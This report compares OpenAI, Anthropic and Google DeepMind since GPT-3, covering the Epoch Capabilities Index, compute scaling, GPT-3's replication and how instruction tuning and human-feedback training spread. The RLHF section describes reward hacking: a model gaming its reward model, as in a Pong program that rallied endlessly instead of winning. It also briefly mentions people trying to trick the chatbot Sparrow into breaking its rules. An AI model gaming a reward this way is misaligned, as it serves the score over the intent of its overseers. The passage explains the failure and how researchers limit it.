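# Which company has led frontier AI since GPT-3: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

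## The three laboratories and what counts as leading

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write, program and carry out longer tasks on a computer. Since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the most capable model has always come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Leads have become shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed first for 352 days on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from results on more than 50 tests. Epoch counted 17 more leaders up to June 2026, which stayed first for a median of about seven weeks.

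Those figures could have two explanations. Rivals may have learned to catch up faster, or each company may have begun to replace its own models more often. In the second case, a model's short time in the lead is weak evidence about the company that made it. To decide between these explanations, we have to define a lead, specify whether it belongs to a model or a company, and choose how to measure it.

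### The companies

According to Fortune, Google's purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014 alarmed Elon Musk so much that he decided to start a rival with Sam Altman. That rival, OpenAI, opened in 2015 as a nonprofit. It makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, the chatbot that set off the commercial boom in AI. In March 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $852 billion, but a few months later Newsday described it as playing catch-up with Anthropic's Claude.

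Seven people left OpenAI in December 2020 after disagreements over safety and how the company should develop AI, and they founded Anthropic the following month. Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* lists them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jack Clark. Brown had led the training of GPT-3, according to Globes' *שני אחים, עיתונאי ויזם*, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had helped develop the method of training on human feedback that later made ChatGPT possible. Anthropic also has a financial link to its other rival, Google DeepMind. Anthropic's stock-market filing shows that Google's parent, Alphabet, is among its largest backers, alongside Amazon, according to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*.

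Google DeepMind is the oldest of the three laboratories. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it four years later for a reported $650 million, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. Google ran it alongside its own research team, Google Brain, for nine more years. Pichai and Hassabis, in *Google DeepMind*, credit the two teams with AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. Google merged the teams to form Google DeepMind in April 2023, five weeks after GPT-4 came out. Alba and Love (2023) called the merger Google's latest move to keep from falling behind, and Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told staff that the work now needed greater speed and simpler decision-making. Before the merger, then, Google had two separate efforts in the contest.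 The merged laboratory makes the Gemini models. Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Hassabis as its head in August 2026, two months after two senior Google researchers left, Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic.

### Training and testing

A company trains a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. The resulting base model continues a passage fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

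Post-training is all the training a base model receives after pretraining. In instruction tuning, engineers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people judging which answers are better. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. More recently, reinforcement learning has also been used to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each of these methods appeared first in one company's products and later in the others', so the delays help show how fast rivals copy.

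Researchers compare the results using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because very weak models all score near zero and very strong ones all score near 100%. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide to the charts that accompany new models, describes a score as the joint product of the model, its settings (including how long it may reason), the software that passes it tasks and tools, and the scoring method. The guide includes a bet that small changes to each of these would reorder the top five models on most benchmarks. Even as a bet, this is a good reason to distrust a lead of one or two percentage points on one test.

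### Four ways to be ahead

A company ordinarily leads if it has the best model that customers can use. Public rankings mostly measure this, because outside testers can seldom score models they cannot access. Similarly, "the frontier" normally means the highest capability of any released model at a given date.

Rankings of released models depend partly on what each company chooses to release and when, because a company may withhold a stronger model or restrict access to it. In November 2026 Anthropic offered one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2, which had strong safeguards against misuse, was available to all paying subscribers, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research had to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Cyber to approved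 security customers in the same month, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. When METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic between August and October 2026, its evidence included benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to Globaia's collection of charts on AI progress.

Being first to a method is a separate achievement from later having the best model that uses it. Epoch AI records OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, as the first reasoning models.

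A company can also lead in one field of work while trailing in another during the same month. On FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark of programming tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 61.2%. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%.

### Leads and lags

A model's time at the top is the number of days from when it takes first place on a measure until another model overtakes it. A company-level lead is the unbroken time that one company's models hold first place, even if one replaces another, so it can last much longer than any single model's. On the ECI, o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and then o1 led for 98. Both are OpenAI models, so the company led for 194 days, until Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 in March 2025.

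This was not an isolated case. Globaia counts 12 occasions between March 2023 and November 2026 on which the top ECI score passed from one laboratory to another. Epoch's 17 changes of leading model had all happened by June 2026. Even if every one of the 12 fell before that date, at least five of the 17 were a company overtaking itself. (The subtraction is rough, because Epoch recalculates old scores from time to time and the two counts come from different months.)

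Two further measures describe how quickly rivals follow. Entry lag is the time from the first product using a new method to a rival's first product using it, whatever its quality. Matching lag is the time from a leading model's release to a rival's release of a model at least as capable. A company that quickly releases a weak imitation has a short entry lag but may have a long matching lag.

A company can also match a leader's model without taking the lead. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores about 142 on the ECI, well above the 137 of OpenAI's o1-mini. But OpenAI had already released o1, which scores about 143, so it stayed in front. Companies outside the leading three can likewise match earlier models and still be behind. In October 2026 the best open-weight model in cybersecurity (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese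 company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts it at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI rests on item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around school examinations, where examiners needed to compare pupils who had sat different papers. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them to the score one should expect through a logistic curve:

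expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The score rises towards 100% as capability increases and falls towards zero as it decreases, and the slope determines how sharply the score changes.

Suppose model X scores 72% and model Y scores 25% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a difficulty (D) of 145.4 and a slope (α) of 0.21. Solving the formula for C gives C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α, where s is the score. For X that is 145.4 + 0.94 / 0.21, or about 150. For Y it is 145.4 − 1.10 / 0.21, or about 140, ten points lower.

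WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same ten-point gap in capability would give expected scores of 59% and 39%. A model Z that scored 49% on WeirdML but was never run on ARC-AGI would be estimated at about 145, between X and Y, even though it shares no test with either. Chaining comparisons like this lets Epoch put models from different years on one scale, even when the earlier year's benchmarks have long been saturated.

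The example treats the difficulties and slopes as known, but Epoch has only the table of scores and must estimate all three kinds of number together, choosing the set that best reproduces the table. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach, using least squares to fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model, and publishes the average of that range as the model's ECI, with a 90% interval. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where the curve is informative. The fit uses no information about release dates, computing power or who made the model.

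Benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale, because adding 20 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, as would doubling all those numbers and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two models by convention, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Only distances between models are meaningful, not a capability score of 150 by itself. Epoch found that the frontier rose by about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models, so at that pace one point corresponds to a little under four weeks of progress.

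Epoch counts a new leader whenever a model's central estimate on the index exceeds the previous best, however slightly. In its figures for June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released seven weeks later, scores 161.00. OpenAI keeps first place, but the intervals overlap almost entirely, so the data do not settle which company leads. The public index also omits models from before 2023 because their results are too sparse, so it cannot rank GPT-3 against its contemporaries.

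Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single number is also a simplification. Several Claude models scored higher than the curve predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic tunes its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. The mix of benchmarks in the index can therefore favour one company over another.

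Google DeepMind also funded that paper, and researchers from its safety team helped write it, as Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses. Epoch AI owns the index outright and publishes the code. The formula does not use the identity of a model's developer, so any bias would have to come from the choice of benchmarks or from the scores, some of which developers report themselves. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick flattering results, and tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards.

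### Two other rankings

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores. In July 2026 the index combined nine tests of knowledge work, coding, scientific reasoning and factual accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The firm sometimes changes the benchmarks, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

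Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by the votes of users who compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* puts the number of voters in the millions. Arena's scores measure which answers people prefer, and people can prefer a wrong answer.

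## GPT-3 and the first two years, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Over the next two years, five other models matched or passed it on the same tests, including three from DeepMind and Google Research, which were still separate teams. DeepMind and Google kept their models for their own researchers, while OpenAI sold access to GPT-3. By 2022, therefore, which company led depended on whether one compared published research or products open to outsiders.

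### Learning from the prompt

GPT-3 is a base model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That was ten times as many as any earlier dense model had (a dense model uses all its parameters for every word). OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers commonly estimate training compute, C, from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

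C ≈ 6ND

For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ arithmetic operations.

Until then, developers had usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples. This changed the model's parameters and required new examples for every task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, left the parameters unchanged and put the examples in the prompt. To get a translation, a user types several English phrases with their French equivalents, then one more English phrase, and the model continues the pattern. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning when the prompt held several examples (typically 10 to 100, as many as would fit), one-shot when it held one, and zero-shot when it held only an instruction.

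GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the quiz questions in TriviaQA correctly with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. A fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents scored 68.0%. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, several examples raised GPT-3's score from 76.2% to 86.4%, against a previous record of 68.0%. The same format lowered the smallest GPT-3 model's score by almost 20%. Larger models thus seemed to learn better from a prompt, which gave rivals a reason to build very large models.

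GPT-3 was not the best system on every test. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a story or a set of instructions, it scored 79.3% when shown examples, compared with 85.6% for the best fine-tuned model and 95.6% for people. It also did poorly on RACE, which uses school reading-comprehension exams, and on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. A software bug had left some test questions in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues estimated the effect, found it small for most tests, and flagged or dropped the results that looked inflated.

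Five of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, so within a year of its publication much of the experience of building the model had moved from OpenAI to a new rival.

### The models that caught up

The public Epoch Capabilities Index starts only in 2023, so the evidence for 2020 to 2022 consists of separate benchmark results, and much of it comes from developers testing their own models. Epoch AI also used separate benchmark results when it compared the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with that from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and it noted that there is no single objective measure of long-term progress.

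HellaSwag allows a rough comparison because a zero-shot score exists for all six models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives the scores for GPT-3, Megatron-Turing NLG, Gopher and Chinchilla. *LLaMA* (2023) gives PaLM's score, and *Jurassic-1* (2021) gives Jurassic-1's. The compute figures below are calculated with the formula above, except for PaLM's, which comes from *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022). PaLM's token count is calculated from that figure.

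| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | HellaSwag, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 78.9% |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 79.3% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 80.2% |
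| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 79.2% |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 80.8% |
| PaLM | Google Research | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 83.4% |

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, launched Jurassic-1 in August 2021, Globes reported in *Shashua's A121 Labs launches NLP model to rival GPT-3* (2021). Lieber and colleagues ran ten tests on their own model and on GPT-3, which they reached through OpenAI's commercial service. The two models tied with an average of 66.7%, and both scored 79.3% on HellaSwag. Jurassic-1 was better at plain text prediction in 16 of 19 kinds of writing.

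Lieber and colleagues also found that small changes to a prompt affect scores. Replacing "Question:" and "Answer:" with other labels, or adding a blank line, moved Jurassic-1's score on one set of science questions between 47.5% and 49.7%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-3 scored 75.9% in their test but only 60.5% in OpenAI's. They suggest that such differences could come from the format of the prompts or from a slightly different model behind OpenAI's service. Later papers from DeepMind and Meta used the lower figure. Chinchilla beats GPT-3 on BoolQ by 23 points using that figure, but by only eight using the one from Lieber and colleagues.

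The first announced model to beat GPT-3 on these tests was Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced before DeepMind published Gopher. It beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, BoolQ, LAMBADA and two further tests of common sense, and it beat Gopher on all of these except BoolQ. The comparison with Gopher covers few tasks, because Microsoft and Nvidia had published only tentative results when Gopher came out. Still, they have a reasonable claim to the best published model for a few months around the end of 2021, ahead of all three laboratories.

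The case for Gopher is that it did well across a wide range of tasks. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) compared it with the best earlier language model on each of 124 tasks, and Gopher did better on 100. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 60.0% to GPT-3's 43.9%. But GPT-3 remained better at quiz questions. With 64 examples in the prompt, Gopher scored 61.3% on TriviaQA, ten points below GPT-3. The two were level on HellaSwag, given that chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.4 points. Rae and colleagues also reported a 25-point lead for Gopher on the high-school part of RACE, but Hoffmann and colleagues later cautioned that the scores are not comparable because the two laboratories had used different prompts.

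### More text instead of a bigger model

DeepMind's next model beat Gopher on roughly the same computing budget. Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. Because C ≈ 6ND, doubling the parameters at a fixed budget means halving the text. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and in one of three analyses fitted the error in predicting text, L, to this formula:

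L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the training text grows. Compute is best divided between model size and training text when shifting a little either way would raise the total error.

All three analyses showed that parameters and text should grow in roughly equal proportion. Earlier work led by Jared Kaplan, one of GPT-3's authors, had favoured larger models, and the field had followed it. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's team recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text, whereas equal growth means about 3.2 times as much of each. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training adjustments smaller as a run proceeds. Kaplan's team had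 used the same schedule for runs of every length, which distorted the results of the shorter ones. By the new calculation, a model of GPT-3's size needed around four trillion tokens, more than ten times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU. Forecasters in a prize competition had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, 15 months later. DeepMind published the method in full, and Touvron and colleagues at Meta drew on it for LLaMA. In February 2023, LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks. The same formula puts its training compute at about a quarter of GPT-3's.

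Google Research announced PaLM, a much larger project, a few days after the Chinchilla paper. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported that Google had trained it on 6,144 of its own chips and that it beat earlier large models, including Chinchilla and GPT-3, on 28 of 29 English-language tasks. It also solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, when the prompt included eight examples solved step by step. The previous record, 55%, was set by a version of GPT-3 that researchers had fine-tuned on 7,500 such problems and combined with a calculator and a program for checking answers.

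PaLM used about eight times GPT-3's compute, but results from a smaller version suggest that this does not fully explain its advantage. PaLM 62B, with 62 billion parameters, took about 3.0 × 10²³ operations to train, slightly fewer than GPT-3. It beats GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense tests for which Touvron and colleagues collected scores for both models. By 2022, then, Google could get more out of the same amount of compute than OpenAI had two years earlier.

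### How far behind DeepMind was

DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model of GPT-3's class, by December 2020, about seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. It didn't publish the Gopher paper until December 2021, so the 19 months between the two papers make DeepMind look slower than it was. In an appendix on computing and energy use, Rae and colleagues state that they trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, and the model's documentation also gives its date as December 2020. The team also prepared quickly, collecting the web pages and computer code for its training data only that November.

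Seven months is a fair measure of how fast DeepMind could respond, but it understates OpenAI's head start because OpenAI had also delayed publication. Ben Cottier estimated in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study he completed in late 2022, that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier than it did and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier. That would put the two papers in January 2020 and March 2021, 14 months apart. Cottier thinks both laboratories held back partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

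DeepMind did not release Gopher, so none of these intervals is strictly a matching lag. Among the rivals that outsiders could use, Jurassic-1 was the first to match GPT-3, 15 months after OpenAI's paper.

### What it took to copy GPT-3

Cottier mainly studied how GPT-3's capabilities spread. He examined nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was a dense network trained to predict text and its training used at least 10²³ operations, about a third of GPT-3's total. He defined replication more strictly, as training the same design from scratch and coming within 2% of the original's results on the same benchmarks.

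By that standard, Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, in May 2022, which Rethink Priorities counts as 23 months after GPT-3. It only just qualified, with accuracy about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average across 14 benchmarks, and Cottier describes the threshold as somewhat arbitrary. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to reproduce GPT-3 but had not succeeded.

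DeepMind and AI21 both built models as good as GPT-3 in less than 23 months, but they had set out to build their own models and kept the trained parameters private. Meta let outside researchers download OPT-175B's parameters if it approved their requests. The 23-month interval therefore reflects willingness to copy and share a model more than technical ability.

Cottier found that computing power was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3, followed by expertise. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million, and that computing for the whole project, including experiments and failed attempts, cost $49 million. The equivalent figures for Meta's OPT-175B were $1.7 million and $6 million, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. OpenAI's core team had 25 people and Meta's had 11. Training data was a minor expense,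 at around $660,000 for GPT-3, and OpenAI had published most of the technical details an imitator would need.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data. Cottier concludes that they were held back because they had not realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale. He guesses that if OpenAI had kept its results secret, another developer would have taken six months to make the same discovery, with a range of one to 18 months. DeepMind's speed in training Gopher fits this account but does not prove it, since DeepMind may have been planning a large model anyway. If Cottier is right, OpenAI gave up much of its lead over the best-equipped rivals simply by showing that the method worked.

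### Ahead in research, behind in products

By April 2022 DeepMind and Google Research had each published a model that was better than GPT-3 on most shared tests, but customers could not use either one. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let developers send text to the model from their own software and receive its output. Demand was high enough for a waiting list, and VentureBeat suggested that readers stuck on it try Jurassic-1, a model from AI21 Labs. AI21 offered Jurassic-1 through its own service, where developers could train a custom version with 50 to 100 examples.

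OpenAI's position in products was strong against Google, which sold nothing comparable, and weaker against AI21, whose model was about as capable as the original GPT-3. In 2022, OpenAI improved its products with InstructGPT and later ChatGPT. Anthropic also had a model by that year but did not release it.

Google's stated concerns were about harm. When announcing PaLM, Narang and Chowdhery warned of the risks of models trained on text from the web. They wrote that developers needed to analyse those risks separately for each use, and that work on guardrails against malicious use was still under way. The same concerns apply to LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model that Google had built for conversation, where users would see any offensive or false answers directly. DeepMind was more explicit in its documentation for Gopher, which it intended for its own researchers. It ruled out public access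 and advised against building applications on the model without further work on safety and fairness. Rae and colleagues had found that larger models were more likely to answer toxic prompts with toxic text.

These risks cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 had also learned from web text and OpenAI sold access to it anyway. Cottier lists other reasons for a leading developer to keep its work closed: preserving a technical advantage, protecting commercial secrets, avoiding regulators' attention and limiting damage to its reputation. Reputation probably mattered more to Google, which had an established search business to protect, than to OpenAI, a young company with few customers to lose.

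## How quickly rivals adopted instruction tuning and human feedback

The base GPT-3 model often ignored requests. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story requests. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all trained models to do what users ask, and each had published a working system by September 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic released Claude 104 days later, and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public a week after that. Both rivals had already built similar systems when ChatGPT came out, so these delays mostly reflect how long they took to release one.

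### Training a model on people's preferences

OpenAI described the standard version of the method in March 2022, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, to write and judge answers. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

The training had three steps. In the first, called supervised fine-tuning, labellers wrote good answers to prompts and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had already criticised this method for not distinguishing between an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym, since both depart from the labeller's text.

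The second step therefore used judgements of quality. The model produced between four and nine answers to one prompt, and a labeller ranked them. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. From rankings on 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

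loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer the labeller preferred, y_l the other answer and r the reward model's score. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which also underlies the ECI, turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer y_w. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues compared such scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

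If the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.0, the difference of 1 gives a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers A. If the labeller did prefer A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller preferred B, the loss is about 1.31, and training raises B's score relative to A's.

In the third step, reinforcement learning, the model answered 31,000 prompts from customers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted it to make high-reward answers more likely. This step required no further human judgements.

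The danger is that the model finds answers that score well and are nevertheless bad, because the reward model has never seen anything like them. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, gave an early example from the video game Pong. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the program learned to hit the ball back and forth forever instead of trying to win points. To limit this, researchers subtract a penalty for drifting from the model that came out of the first step. Stiennon and colleagues wrote the full reward as:

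R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model gives answer y to prompt x, π_RL(y|x) is the same probability for the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take answers A and B again, with β at 0.2. If training has made A 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.2 × log 1,000, or 1.38, which leaves a reward of 0.62. If B has become only twice as likely, its penalty is 0.14 and its reward is 0.86. B now earns more than A despite its lower score, so the model has a reason to stay close to where it began.

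Ouyang and colleagues added another term to the training objective, γ log π_RL(x), averaged over passages x from GPT-3's original training text. Feedback training without this term had lowered the model's scores on several benchmarks, including HellaSwag. Adding it raised InstructGPT's HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 in translation and on two reading-comprehension tests.

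### What OpenAI gained from InstructGPT

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-size InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks where the model should use only the text supplied, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

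The labellers who judged the models had also supplied training data, which could have affected the result. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group who had supplied none, and these labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. InstructGPT was also preferred on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, even though those prompts should have suited the older model.

But people can prefer a model with less knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 model of the same size. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts. People's preference for the small model over the full-size GPT-3 is best read as a measure of how much of GPT-3's ability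 ordinary users could not reach.

The training also took little computing. The final version of the full-size InstructGPT used 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second), less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3 itself. A rival that already had a good base model, as Google and DeepMind did, therefore needed little extra computing to follow.

Suitable prompts were hard for rivals to get. Google's version of instruction tuning, published six months before the InstructGPT paper, used tasks from existing research datasets. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote the tasks in more than 60 of these datasets as instructions and trained a 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, on them. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw examples in the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on FLAN's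 data, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting model 78% of the time.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" gave a plausible reason why people preferred InstructGPT to models tuned on research datasets. Those datasets consist largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison favours InstructGPT somewhat, because the test prompts came from the same kind of customer as its training prompts. Even so, OpenAI's early start in products had given it better training data, because it had real requests from users and Google had no such collection.

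### Whether the rivals copied OpenAI

OpenAI and DeepMind developed the human feedback method together, so neither can really be said to have copied it from the other. Christiano and colleagues, who came from both laboratories, showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. About 900 judgements were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They acknowledged that learning from human judgements was an older idea. Their advance was to make it work with deep neural networks while using little of people's time.

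OpenAI then took the lead in applying the method to language. It published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, and a year later Stiennon and colleagues used preferences to train models that summarise Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation. Any laboratory could read this result 18 months before InstructGPT showed the same effect on a larger scale.

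DeepMind also kept working on human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues took their aim for InstructGPT, a model that acts on its user's intentions, from DeepMind's research plan *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In March 2022, the same month as the InstructGPT paper, DeepMind published *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. It described GopherCite, a system that DeepMind trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning to back its answers with quotations.

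DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow followed in September. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, built it from Chinchilla and let it search Google for evidence. Besides asking people which answer they preferred, they wrote 23 rules, such as a ban on threats, and asked people to trick Sparrow into breaking a specific rule. They trained a separate reward model to predict violations. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these conversations. When it answered a factual question and gave evidence, the evidence supported the answer 78% of the time.

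Anthropic published its first paper on the subject in December 2021, before the InstructGPT paper. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) got a model to behave as an assistant with only a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations. They also found that models learned more from ranked preferences than from imitation on tasks where quality was a matter of degree.

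By April 2022 Anthropic had a full system for training models with human feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company trained models of up to 52 billion parameters and updated them roughly every week with new judgements from people using the latest version. Anthropic skipped the stage in which labellers write demonstrations, and it collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, whereas OpenAI had put helpfulness first in training InstructGPT and left refusals for later work.

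Differences this large suggest that the rivals did not simply work from OpenAI's recipe. Anthropic's paper also appeared only a month after OpenAI's, so the work must already have been under way. Glaese and colleagues, however, described Sparrow's cycle of collecting judgements and retraining as similar to that of Ouyang and of Stiennon, so DeepMind did borrow part of its procedure from OpenAI. Overall, the three laboratories pursued the same line of research, with OpenAI somewhat ahead on language and well ahead in having customers.

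### How the knowledge travelled

Researchers carried much of this work from one company to another. Jan Leike worked on the 2017 project at DeepMind and by 2022 was co-leading the InstructGPT team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving moved from Ziegler's team at OpenAI to DeepMind, where he was the last-named author on the Sparrow paper. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, but had joined Anthropic by the time the InstructGPT paper came out, and was first author on Anthropic's assistant paper. Jacob Menick, who led the GopherCite paper at DeepMind, appears in OpenAI's acknowledgements for ChatGPT.

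"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) had six authors, including Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, so Anthropic did not have to learn the method from outside. Brown had connections to all three companies, because the conference version of the paper lists Google Brain as his employer. Author lists show that each laboratory employed people who had already used human feedback elsewhere, but they cannot show what anyone passed on to a new employer.

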